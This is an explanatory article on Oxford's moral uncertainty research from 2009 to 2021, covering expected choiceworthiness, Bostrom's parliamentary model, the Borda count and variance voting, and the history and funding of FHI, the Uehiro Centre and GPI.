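# Moral uncertainty research at Oxford, 2009–2021: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Uehiro Centre and the Global Priorities Institute

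## Moral uncertainty and the state of the subject before 2009

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are correct, rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a woman with £20 to spend. She knows that the money would buy four bed nets and protect eight children from malaria for two years, but she doesn't know whether she has a duty to give it away or may spend it on dinner. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty study how people should act while they are unsure. Some write instead of normative uncertainty, which also includes uncertainty about theories of rational choice and of knowledge.

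Between 2009 and 2021, a small group of philosophers at the University of Oxford did much of the research on moral uncertainty. They were connected through the Faculty of Philosophy, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and, from 2018, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). An institute can pay a researcher's salary, fund a project, supervise a doctorate or only provide a room, and judging what Oxford's institutions contributed requires distinguishing between these roles.

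How much the subject matters depends on how sure anyone is entitled to be about ethics. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Maryland, points to centuries of unresolved argument between schools of moral philosophy, and to practices such as slavery that many societies once accepted and that people now find repugnant. Tarsney reasons that our descendants will probably think some of our convictions absurd too. MacAskill and colleagues cite a finding from psychology that people who say they are 98 per cent certain of something are wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Nobody can run that test on moral beliefs, because there are no established correct answers to check them against, so applying the finding to ethics is an extrapolation, though it seems a fair one.

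### Susan and the drug

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) separates the two kinds of uncertainty with two cases about a doctor named Susan. The first, adapted from the philosopher Frank Jackson, involves only uncertainty about facts. Susan's patient Greg has either condition X or condition Y. She thinks each is equally likely and cannot find out more. Drug A cures him completely if he has X and kills him if he has Y, drug C does the reverse, and drug B almost cures him either way. If a full cure is worth 100, a near cure 99 and death 0, drug B is certain to yield 99, while A and C each average 50. Susan should give drug B, though she knows that one of the other two would do slightly better.

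In the second case Susan knows all the facts but is unsure about morality. She has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness: Greg, who is human, and Harold and Harry, who are chimpanzees. The whole vial will cure either Greg or both chimpanzees. If she splits it among the three, Greg recovers to 99 per cent of full health and each chimpanzee to 50 per cent. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. The middle columns below show MacAskill's scores, and the last column shows their average.

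| Option | If chimpanzees do not matter morally | If they matter as much as humans | Average at one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all of the drug to Greg | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| Give all of it to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

One entry in the second column of scores looks like a mistake. Greg recovers fully under the first option whatever chimpanzees are worth, so by the thesis's own scoring method that option should get 100 there, not 0. Correcting this raises the option's average to 100 and leaves splitting well ahead.

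Splitting is also the one option Susan can be certain is not the best. If chimpanzees don't matter, Greg loses a point of health for nothing, and if they do, she achieves one point less than she would have by giving them everything. But she can lose at most that one point by splitting, whereas either of the other options might be a grave wrong. A rule that only selects options some moral theory ranks first can't select splitting, which is why the case has been so influential in the debate.

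### Credence, choiceworthiness and the problem of comparison

Susan's credence in a moral theory is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1, and here it is one half for each. The scores stand for choiceworthiness: how strong the reasons for an option are, according to a given theory, once everything that theory cares about is in. Multiply each score by the credence in its theory, add up the results, and the total is the option's expected choiceworthiness. In symbols, for an option A and theories T₁ to Tₙ:

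EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

C(Tᵢ) is a person's credence in moral theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means multiplying the two for each theory, adding the results, and picking the option with the highest total. The rule copies expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual risk, but replaces possible states of the world with moral theories.

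The addition makes sense only if a point in one column is worth the same as a point in the other. This is an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how the stakes according to one theory compare with the stakes according to another. In Susan's case, the comparison takes little work. The two views agree about the value of Greg's health and differ only over who else counts, so his health is a natural common measure.

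Most pairs of theories are not so easy to compare. A theory that assigns quantities to options may fix only the relative sizes of the gaps between them, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different zeros and different degrees. If a set of scores CW represents such a theory, then so does k × CW + c, for any positive k and any c, and the theory doesn't determine which k to use when comparing it with a second theory. In Susan's case, a wide range of k gives the same result. With the slip corrected, multiplying all the scores in the second column by any k between 1/99 and 99 would still leave splitting as the best option. Other theories only rank the options, with no distances between them, so there is nothing to average.

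The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a harder case. A person can save five people by killing one innocent person. She divides her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is whichever produces the most welfare, and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. What she should do depends entirely on whether a net loss of four lives matters more according to utilitarianism than breaking the prohibition does according to the other theory. At least one of the theories is false, so it is hard to see what could make either answer true, or how anyone could find out.

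The Oxford philosopher John Broome compared the difficulty to averaging a distance in kilometres with a speed in kilometres per hour. MacAskill thinks wholesale scepticism goes too far, because people make such comparisons all the time and seem to understand one another. For instance, it sounds plainly true that breaking a deathbed promise is a much worse wrong on ordinary non-consequentialist views, which do not judge acts by their results alone, than on a utilitarianism that counts only pleasure and pain. That reply shows at most that some comparisons are meaningful. It leaves open what makes comparisons true and how to discover which ones are true, which MacAskill treats as the two deep questions.

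### Earlier writers

Catholic theologians had argued over a version of the problem centuries before. Bartolomé de Medina published on it in 1577, Blaise Pascal in 1657 and Alphonsus Liguori in 1755. They disagreed about how confident a person must be that an act is permissible before doing it. The Jansenists, a strict party to which Tarsney assigns Pascal, demanded near certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more permissive Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Kant later took the strict side. Neither rule, stated this way, accounts for how bad the act would be if it turned out to be wrong, which is what Susan's decision depends on.

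Analytic philosophers came to the question late, often through medical ethics. Greenwell and Pfeiffer discussed abortion in papers from 1977 and 1985. In *Moral uncertainty and human embryo experimentation* (1994), Oddie considered that an embryo might have a moral status close to a person's, that of any small cluster of cells, or something in between. He treated the experimenter's choice as a dilemma that arises from uncertainty about the values themselves.

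James Hudson gave the first modern statement of the comparison problem in 1989. He imagined someone torn between a theory on which only pleasure is good and another on which only self-realisation is. This person is sure that one of the two is worthless, so she is sure that they have no common measure, and Hudson concluded that hedging between them is impossible. Edward Gracely agreed in 1996 and argued that people should follow the theory most likely to be right. This rule is simple and avoids comparisons between theories, but it has a serious drawback. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person has 49 per cent credence that the members of some species have moral standing. Gracely's rule would let her do them massive harm for a very slight human benefit.

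The first modern book on moral uncertainty was Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), and Tarsney dates the recent interest in the subject to its publication. Lockhart adapted decision theory to moral doubt and argued that people should sometimes act against what they feel to be right. To get around the comparison problem, he proposed a principle of equity among moral theories, which rescales the scores in each decision so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size for every theory. Susan's corrected columns then become 1, 0.99, 0 and 0, 0.99, 1, and splitting wins by 0.99 to 0.5. But because the rescaling is redone for every decision, a theory on which a choice is trivial gets as much influence as one on which it is momentous, and the same good can be worth one unit of another good in one decision and two in the next. The philosopher Andrew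 Sepielli pressed these objections, and Tarsney knew of nobody who had defended the principle since.

Brian Weatherson raised a different objection in a 2002 review of Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*. Peter Singer had argued for years that people should not eat meat and should give more to famine relief. Even those who reject Singer's arguments agree that doing as he recommends is permissible, and many feel some doubt about doing otherwise. If avoiding moral risk is what matters, they should all do as Singer says even if his arguments don't persuade them. Weatherson suspected that such striking consequences might refute the principle.

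In a 2006 paper, Jacob Ross asked which moral theories are worthy of acceptance, where accepting a theory means aiming at whatever it recommends. MacAskill points out that this framing fits Susan's case poorly, since no theory in which she has any credence recommends splitting the drug. Ross's more lasting contribution was to raise the problem of fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence but enormous stakes can determine the choice. He saw two possible responses, which were to accept the conclusion, however strange, or to hold that it is a mistake to give such theories more than infinitesimal credence.

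Sepielli began teaching at Toronto in 2009, took his doctorate at Rutgers in 2010, and held no Oxford post until a visiting professorship in 2019. His thesis defended choosing the action with the highest expected value. To compare value across rival theories, Sepielli looked for common ground between them. If one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, a person unsure between them can take a unit of welfare to be worth the same on both and measure everything else against it. The method suits theories that overlap, but it gives little help in comparing utilitarian and Kantian theories, which may share no value to start from.

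None of these writers worked at FHI, and most of this literature is older than the institute. It was also very small. As late as 2020, MacAskill and colleagues wrote that one modern book and fewer than twenty published articles had dealt with the topic at length.

### The Oxford institutions and their people

| Institution | Founded | Purpose | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty of Philosophy | Before the other three | Teaching and research in philosophy across the university | John Broome, supervisor of MacAskill's doctorate with Krister Bykvist |
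| Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics | 2003 | Debate and reasoned reflection on practical ethics | Julian Savulescu, director |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Research across disciplines on big-picture questions for human civilisation | Nick Bostrom, founder and director; Toby Ord, research fellow; Owen Cotton-Barratt, researcher |
| Global Priorities Institute | January 2018 | Academic research on how to do the most good with limited resources | Hilary Greaves, first director; William MacAskill, research fellow |

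According to the *About Us* page of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a Japanese charity, the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, established a professorship in practical ethics in 2002, and the Centre followed within the Faculty a year later. Savulescu held the professorship from the start. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a final report by one of FHI's long-serving researchers, also dates the Centre to 2003. The university's podcast listing for the Centre gives 2002, the year the professorship was established.

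The institutions were connected. FHI grew up "inside and alongside" the Uehiro Centre, in Sandberg's words, and the two shared an office building until FHI moved out in 2021. FHI also answered to the Faculty, which administered its money and hiring until FHI closed in April 2024.

The institutes also shared people. Bostrom proposed a parliament of moral theories in 2009 while at FHI, where Ord was a research fellow. Ord was also his later collaborators' most frequent co-author on the subject. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Uehiro Centre Annual Report 2021-22* (2022) describes Ord as a former student of the Centre. MacAskill finished his doctorate in 2014, four years before GPI opened, and was an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford and a GPI research fellow by the time the 2020 book appeared. Bykvist, the book's third author, was by then a professor in Stockholm.

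## The parliamentary model at FHI, and the Uehiro Centre's part

The parliamentary model was FHI's main early contribution to the subject. Nick Bostrom (2009) introduced it publicly in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, a New Year's Day post on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Sandberg counts among FHI's early outreach.

Bostrom began with the difficulty of using the standard theory of choice under risk to handle moral uncertainty. That theory tells people to maximise expected utility, but many moral theories deny that they always should. Even theories that judge acts only by their results are hard to combine. Suppose someone divides her credence between total utilitarianism, which counts the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism, which counts happiness per person. Creating a new person who is happy, but less happy than everyone else, might add 5 units to the total and take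 2 from the average. It is unclear how confident in the total view she would have to be before going ahead.

### How the parliament works

Bostrom proposed that a person unsure which moral theory is right should do whatever an imaginary parliament would decide. Each theory in which she has some credence sends delegates in proportion to that credence, so a theory she thinks 10 per cent likely gets 10 seats in 100. The delegates bargain, offering support on one issue in return for support on another, and then vote.

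Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with more than half the seats would win every vote and never need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, and that an option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This rule has since been named proportional chances voting. The delegates never learn that the option with the most votes in fact always wins.

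An example shows why the trick matters. A person has 60 per cent credence in theory 1 and 40 per cent in theory 2, and the theories disagree about two issues. Under theory 1, winning issue 1 is worth 10 points and winning issue 2 is worth 1 point. Under theory 2, these values are reversed.

| Procedure | Points for theory 1 | Points for theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 11 | 0 |
| Proportional chances, no trade (average) | 6.6 | 4.4 |
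| Trade of votes | 10 | 10 |

Under majority rule, theory 1's delegates win both votes. They have no reason to trade, since giving up issue 2 would lose them a point and gain them nothing. Under proportional chances, theory 1's delegates win each vote only 60 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 points, while theory 2's delegates average 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. Both sides then gain from a swap in which all 100 delegates vote theory 1's way on issue 1 and theory 2's way on issue 2. Because both votes are unanimous after the swap, it makes no difference that no lottery is actually held.

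The delegates can bargain without an exchange rate between the theories. If all of theory 2's scores were 1,000 times larger, its delegates would want the same swap and would still have only 40 votes to offer. Maximising expected choiceworthiness divides the issues the same way as the swap under the original scores, but under the larger ones theory 2 also wins issue 1, by 400 to 6. The parliament resists fanaticism because delegates can't gain votes by claiming that more is at stake.

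Small minorities do less well. Theory 1's delegates will accept the swap only if they hold less than about 91 per cent of the seats. With 95 seats they would average 10.45 points without a deal, more than the swap would give them, so they would refuse. They might still trade some votes, say 30 on issue 2 in return for theory 2's five votes on issue 1. The model only pretends to randomise, to avoid the drawbacks of actually doing so, and both sides would expect to gain under the pretended rule. But theory 2 would have only 35 votes on issue 2, so under the real counting rule it would lose both issues and get nothing for the votes it gave up.

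Minority theories have more influence in Bostrom's own example. Someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism would mostly live selfishly, but might give part of her income to research on existential risks, the risks that humanity will die out or permanently lose its potential. Bostrom thought it wise to use a model that stops a person's favourite theory from deciding everything but still leaves room for unusual, ambitious projects, provided they don't sacrifice what matters most according to other major theories.

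He called the model a kind of metaphor and said that he and Ord did not think it was exactly correct. In a later comment, which *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reproduces, he added that the model had no rule for setting the agenda and no full account of which tactics, such as blackmail, the delegates must forgo. He also said that he and Ord were writing a paper, with methods that worked in a few special cases and arguments against some other solutions.

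### Twelve years without a paper

Ord gave a seminar entitled "Moral uncertainty" on 18 November 2009 (Oxford Martin School, *James Martin Advanced Research Seminar Series*, 2009). The joint paper did not follow, and in March 2018 a Timelines Wiki entry still described it as apparently unpublished.

Outsiders tried to work out a formal version of the model. In 2014 *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* invited readers of LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias, to do this together in small steps. One reader raised a case in which there is only one decision to make. Theory 1 implies that option A is vastly worse than option B, theory 2 implies that A is a tiny bit better, and theory 2 is slightly more probable. Since the delegates have nothing else to trade, theory 2's delegates win and the person does A. The commenter thought this a bad result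 and saw no good reason to exclude such cases, since someone might face an important decision on her deathbed. Another reader suggested starting from economists' models of bargaining instead of voting, an approach that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later developed in a GPI working paper.

Five years later, little had changed. In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, richard_ngo (2019) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that people in the movement often mentioned the idea, but that no paper seemed to develop it in detail. They still linked most often to Bostrom's post.

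### Newberry and Ord's version

FHI published a full treatment in 2021 as a technical report, Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Newberry and Ord date the original suggestion to Bostrom in 2006 and say that he developed it with Ord. They describe the moral parliament as a family of possible methods, because real parliaments use many voting rules and each has some theoretical defect. They tentatively choose proportional chances voting, in which a lottery gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. Again, the delegates only believe that the lottery will take place, and the option with the most votes wins. Before each vote, delegates may trade support, propose new options or agree on a compromise. Even a large party has reason to bargain with a small one, since any option with votes appears to have some chance of winning.

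Newberry and Ord's test case is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of animals such as pigs matters too but that of clams is negligible, 10 per cent that all animals count, and 20 per cent that eating pork is absolutely forbidden. Newberry and Ord compare four approaches and redescribe the three older ones as parliaments, each with its own rules.

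| Approach | Kira's dinner | As a parliament |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory: follow the likeliest theory, as Gracely proposed | Pork pie | The largest party takes every decision |
| My Favourite Option: choose the option most likely to be permissible | Linguine | Delegates approve any number of options, without deals or tactics |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Probably lentil curry | Delegates score every option and the highest total wins, without deals or tactics |
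| Moral parliament with proportional chances | Probably lentil curry | Delegates bargain, then cast one vote each |

Newberry and Ord reach the last verdict by judgement rather than calculation. It is doubtful that lentils would win, although they look like the natural compromise because no delegate strongly objects to them. The 40 delegates for human welfare and the 30 for pigs but not clams all prefer linguine to lentils, because Kira would enjoy it more. The 20 who object only to pork are indifferent, and the remaining 10 prefer lentils. Those 10 would have to trade for other delegates' votes, and they have little to offer if dinner is the only matter before the parliament. The verdict is easier to defend if the parliament settles many questions together, so that the 10 can give way on something else.

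The parliament has a clearer advantage over My Favourite Theory. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism, with 9 per cent in each of ten versions, and 10 per cent confident in egoism. Under My Favourite Theory, she should follow egoism, even if the act it recommends is wrong according to all ten versions of utilitarianism. In a parliament, it makes no difference whether the 90 utilitarian delegates belong to one party or ten, provided they agree about the decision.

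Newberry and Ord acknowledge that if every approach is a parliament of some kind, the parliamentary idea may add little of substance. They reply that the common framework makes the approaches easier to compare and lets philosophers borrow results from political theory. They also argue that at least some parliaments differ from every version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, because they can settle on compromises that it can't.

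For example, suppose option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on the other, option B scores 1 and 10, and option C scores 5 on both. C has some appeal because it is more than barely tolerable on both theories. But A or B always has higher expected choiceworthiness than C, whatever the credences in the two theories and the exchange rate between them. This is because C lies below the straight line joining A and B on a graph of the two scores.

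It is also much less clear that the parliament Newberry and Ord prefer would choose C. If each theory has half the delegates, a lottery between A and B gives both sides an average of 5.5, so delegates who go by averages would prefer it to the certain 5 from C. If the split is unequal, the larger side still does better on average from the lottery, so the two sides could agree on C only if at least the larger side's delegates disliked risk.

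The main theoretical defect that Newberry and Ord admit is that the parliament's choices can form a cycle. Suppose a person has equal credence in three theories. The first ranks three options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Years earlier, a commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* had sketched the same cycle. The commenter had already written a paper on similar procedures with Ord and MacAskill.

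The harm this does depends on how many decisions the parliament takes at once. If it meets separately for each one, delegates can't concede a minor point now in return for a major one later. The person may then make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series she could have made. If the parliament meets once to settle everything she will ever do, the problem disappears, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene it, which is sensible but doesn't remove the dilemma.

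They suspect that some such defect is nearly unavoidable. In a 2013 doctoral thesis at Rutgers, Nick Beckstead showed that every way of handling uncertainty about facts is either reckless about tiny chances of enormous stakes, too timid about them, or liable to rank options in a cycle. If the result carries over to moral uncertainty, any method that avoids fanaticism must have one of the other two faults. Another difficulty is that political theorists have no accepted account of the ideal parliament, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness is modelled on a widely accepted theory. Specifying the moral parliament completely might be about as hard as finding such an account.

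### FHI's money and its closure

In its first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg recalls that they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. FHI's first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, concerned the ethics of human enhancement. Between 2005 and 2016 about 60 per cent of FHI's money came from the Oxford Martin School, the university's interdisciplinary research school. Private donors supplied about 20 per cent, as did the insurer Amlin, which was paying for research on risk models in insurance. The small staff and the need for funding may help explain why a paper on the parliamentary model was delayed.

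In 2015 the European Research Council awarded Bostrom a grant that explicitly covered moral uncertainty. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) announced the award. His team was to look for something better than the precautionary principle, which calls for holding back from a possibly catastrophic technology until scientists have resolved the uncertainty about it. *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, in the European Union's research project database CORDIS, lists one aim as developing methods that combine voting theory with existing work on moral uncertainty. This fits the moral parliament, and Newberry and Ord credit the Council's funding on their first page. The project's last reporting period ended in March 2021.

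Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave FHI larger sums, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI grew to about 40 staff. In 2018 it opened the Research Scholars Programme, under Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. Toby Newberry was in this programme when he wrote the report with Ord, who was in FHI's macrostrategy group. FHI provided the grant and both authors' posts, and it published the report.

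The expansion ended in 2020, when the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. Much of the 2018 grant, which came from the largest donation the Faculty had then received, remained unspent. Lead researchers and much of the junior cohort left. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The freeze can't explain the twelve-year wait between Bostrom's post and the 2021 report, because eleven of those years had passed before it began.

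Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He reports that FHI needed 308 emails before it could spend one small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. But he also mentions the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring, which would have constrained an institute growing this fast. His account gives FHI's side of the dispute, and he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

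### The Uehiro Centre as an early home

The Uehiro Centre provided early researchers in this field with colleagues and a place to work. People from the Centre and FHI shared a building and wrote for the same blog, Practical Ethics. An undated list of its contributors includes Bostrom and Sandberg of FHI, and Savulescu and others from the Centre. The Centre also provided audiences for visiting researchers, including one that Tarsney thanks in the acknowledgements to the Maryland thesis.

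Evidence that the Centre paid for any of the work is much harder to find. Ord is the most likely person to have been paid. His University of Oxford profile dates his graduate studies there to 2003–2009, so he was probably still finishing his doctorate when Bostrom's post appeared. The contributor list on Practical Ethics describes him as a research associate of both the Centre and FHI, a position that can be unpaid. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's undated biography, *Toby Ord*, his main academic post after the doctorate was a junior research fellowship at Balliol College, and he held his positions at the two institutes alongside it.

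Ord's 2009 seminar doesn't settle the matter, because the Oxford Martin School listing names no organiser and the other speakers included people from both institutes. On this evidence, the Centre hosted and encouraged research on moral uncertainty. FHI employed and funded people to do that research, but there is no sign that the Centre did.

The Centre outlasted FHI by less than six months, but it was replaced by a larger institute. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) describes an agreement, signed in Tokyo in February 2024, under which the Uehiro Foundation would pay for this successor. The Uehiro Oxford Institute replaced the Centre on 1 October, with the philosopher Roger Crisp as its first director, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024). It belongs to the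 university's Humanities Division and is independent of any faculty. In the annual report, Crisp, who had directed the Centre since 2022, thanked the Faculty of Philosophy for two decades of support. He was much warmer about the Faculty than Sandberg was, although he was writing in an official publication and expected to keep working with the Faculty.

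## Expected choiceworthiness: the doctoral research and the 2020 book

Bostrom and Ord never published their joint paper on the moral parliament, but many of Ord's ideas about moral uncertainty were published through the work of a doctoral student, William MacAskill. The two first met in a graveyard at St Edmund Hall, an Oxford college, where they talked for five hours, and they had many more long meetings afterwards. MacAskill writes in the acknowledgements to his doctoral thesis that without the first meeting he would not have had the confidence to pursue the topic. He wrote a shorter thesis on moral uncertainty in 2010 for the BPhil, Oxford's graduate degree in philosophy, and submitted the doctoral thesis in February 2014.

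Krister Bykvist and John Broome supervised MacAskill's doctorate. He thanks seven bodies for supporting his graduate degrees and his visits to New York University and Princeton: St Edmund Hall, St Anne's College, the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Pirie-Reid Fund, the Fulbright Commission, the St Andrew's Society of Washington D.C. and the Society for Applied Philosophy. The list does not include FHI or the Uehiro Centre. Any help from FHI came through Ord. According to a 2014 interview by Luke Muehlhauser, MacAskill's next post was a research fellowship at Emmanuel College, Cambridge, rather than a job at an Oxford institute.

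A second Oxford thesis, Riedener's *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (2015), followed a year later. It addresses the narrower question of which options are better when a person is unsure what makes things good, leaving aside duties and rights. Broome and Hilary Greaves supervised the thesis, and the Clarendon Fund and the Swiss Study Foundation funded it.

Riedener derived the rule of maximising expected value from simpler principles. Riedener proved that a ranking of options under moral uncertainty must follow expected value if it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a Pareto condition. The axioms are the standard conditions for consistent choice among gambles. Under the Pareto condition, roughly, an option is better if some theories favour it and none oppose it. Anyone who rejects the rule must therefore reject at least one of these principles. The basic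 theorem assumes that all the theories share a precise common scale. Riedener doubted that they always do, and extended the theorem to cover looser comparisons.

### Theories on a common scale

MacAskill's thesis and the book that grew out of it deal with the comparison problem according to how much information the moral theories supply, an approach MacAskill and colleagues call "divide and conquer".

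| What the theories supply | Method |
|---|---|
| Scores on a common scale | Maximise expected choiceworthiness |
| Rankings only | Borda count |
| Scores with no common unit | Variance voting |

The book argues that when moral theories share a scale, people should maximise expected choiceworthiness, because moral uncertainty deserves the same treatment as any other kind. It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral theories even if moral truths hold necessarily. The thousandth digit of π is also a necessary truth, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

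People may not know which kind of uncertainty they have. Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat a person, but unsure whether a chicken is one. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have good reason to spend money finding out which one she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

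Another worry about this rule, raised by Weatherson, is that anyone who cares about moral risk must give as much as Peter Singer recommends. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes there is no moral reason against giving. Someone who doubts Singer may think she has more reason to spend the money on herself, her family and her friends, so what she should do depends on how much is at stake on each side.

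They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. Most people would think it wrong to refuse to spend that sum to rescue a drowning child, even if the rescue had only a one in ten chance of success. This suggests that at least ten times as much is at stake if Singer is right as if he is wrong, so a one in ten credence in his view is enough to make giving the better choice. At a one in a hundred chance of rescue the intuition weakens, and someone with less than 1 per cent credence in Singer's view could perhaps keep the money. The reply defeats the automatic argument for giving, but anyone who finds Singer moderately plausible would still have to give a great deal.

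### Theories that only rank options

Some theories provide no scores to average. On the book's reading, Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but doesn't specify how much worse. MacAskill and colleagues treat such theories as voters whose votes count in proportion to a person's credence in them, without the bargaining that takes place between delegates in Bostrom's parliament.

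They choose the Borda count as their voting rule. When there are no ties, an option gets one point from each theory for every option it outranks. Its total score is the sum of these points, weighted by the credence in each theory. In the book's example, a judge named Julia is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. A retrial would make a riot much less likely.

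| Option | Utilitarianism (0.35) | Common-sense morality (0.34) | Duty-based theory (0.31) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Order a retrial | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Acquit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.96 |

Following the most likely theory would mean convicting the defendant, which the other two theories rank last. A retrial ranks first or second on all three theories and wins easily.

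Many voting theorists prefer methods that elect an option if it beats every other option head to head. These methods would also choose the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because they violate Updating Consistency, the condition that becoming more confident in a theory should not make the outcome worse by that theory's standards.

They illustrate the failure with a military commander who has four plans and credence in five moral theories. One of the rejected methods picks the plan whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, which is plan D. The commander then hears new arguments for a theory that ranks the plans C, D, B, A, and her credence in it rises from one sixteenth to one quarter. The method now picks B, which that theory ranks below D. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that all methods of this type have the same fault. Under the Borda count, the same change in credence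 moves the choice from A, which the theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second.

The Borda count is also flawed, because duplicate options can change the result. Suppose someone can do nothing about a runaway train, switch it to another track so that it kills one person instead of five, or push a large man into its path. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks switching first and doing nothing last. She divides the rest equally between two Kantian theories that both rank doing nothing first, but one ranks switching and pushing equally while the other prefers switching. With points deducted for every option ranked higher, switching wins by 50 points to 40. But if she can flick the switch either left or right, with the same effect, doing nothing outranks three options on the Kantian theories instead of two, and wins by 60 to 50.

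Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested fixing this by giving each option a size, so that dividing an option also divides its size. If the three original options are equally large, switching wins however many ways there are to flick the switch. But the result depends on the sizes. If pushing the man took up a quarter of the total instead of a third, doing nothing would win. The method therefore needs a reason for assigning one set of sizes rather than another.

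### Theories with no common unit

Other theories do score options, but they give no way to convert one theory's units into another's. MacAskill's thesis gives the example of a person equally unsure between average and total utilitarianism. She must choose between three futures: A, with N people at a welfare level of 100; B, with 10N people at 99; and C, with 1,000N people at 1. B scores within 1 per cent of the best option on both theories, so it looks like the natural compromise whatever N is.

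No fixed exchange rate gives that answer for every N. Let one unit of average welfare be worth M units of total welfare. M must be below 890 for B to beat A when N is 1, and above about 1,020 for B to beat C when N is 10,000. MacAskill compares N = 1 with N = 1,000. Some rates would work for both of those values, which he misses because of an arithmetic slip, but his conclusion holds over the range from 1 to 10,000.

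Variance voting handles such cases by rescaling the scores so that each theory's scores have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean. In the following example, a person has 0.7 credence in theory 1 and 0.3 in theory 2.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Expected score | Theory 1, rescaled | Theory 2, rescaled | Expected score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
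| A | 0 | 1,000 | 300 | −1.22 | 1.22 | −0.49 |
| B | 10 | 500 | 157 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 14 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0.49 |

Theory 1's scores have a mean of 10 and a variance of (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 66.7. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 8.16. Theory 2's scores have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 408. Subtracting each theory's mean from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation gives the rescaled columns.

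A wins on the raw scores, but only because theory 2's numbers are larger. After rescaling, C wins because the person has more confidence in theory 1. If the original numbers were on a true common scale, A would be the right choice, and rescaling would ignore how much more is at stake under theory 2. MacAskill and colleagues therefore reserve variance voting for theories that have no common unit.

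Lockhart's rule, which equalises the gap between each theory's best and worst options, would also choose C here. The two methods diverge when theories spread their scores differently. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that puts nearly every act at the top or the bottom of its scale. She has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion lives saved, with most acts near the middle. If Lockhart's rule equalises the two scales across all possible decisions, it treats a lie under the absolutist theory as equal in badness to ten billion lives of agony under the utilitarian one. Sophie then mustn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. Normalising by variance uses every score, so it shrinks the absolutist theory's scale.

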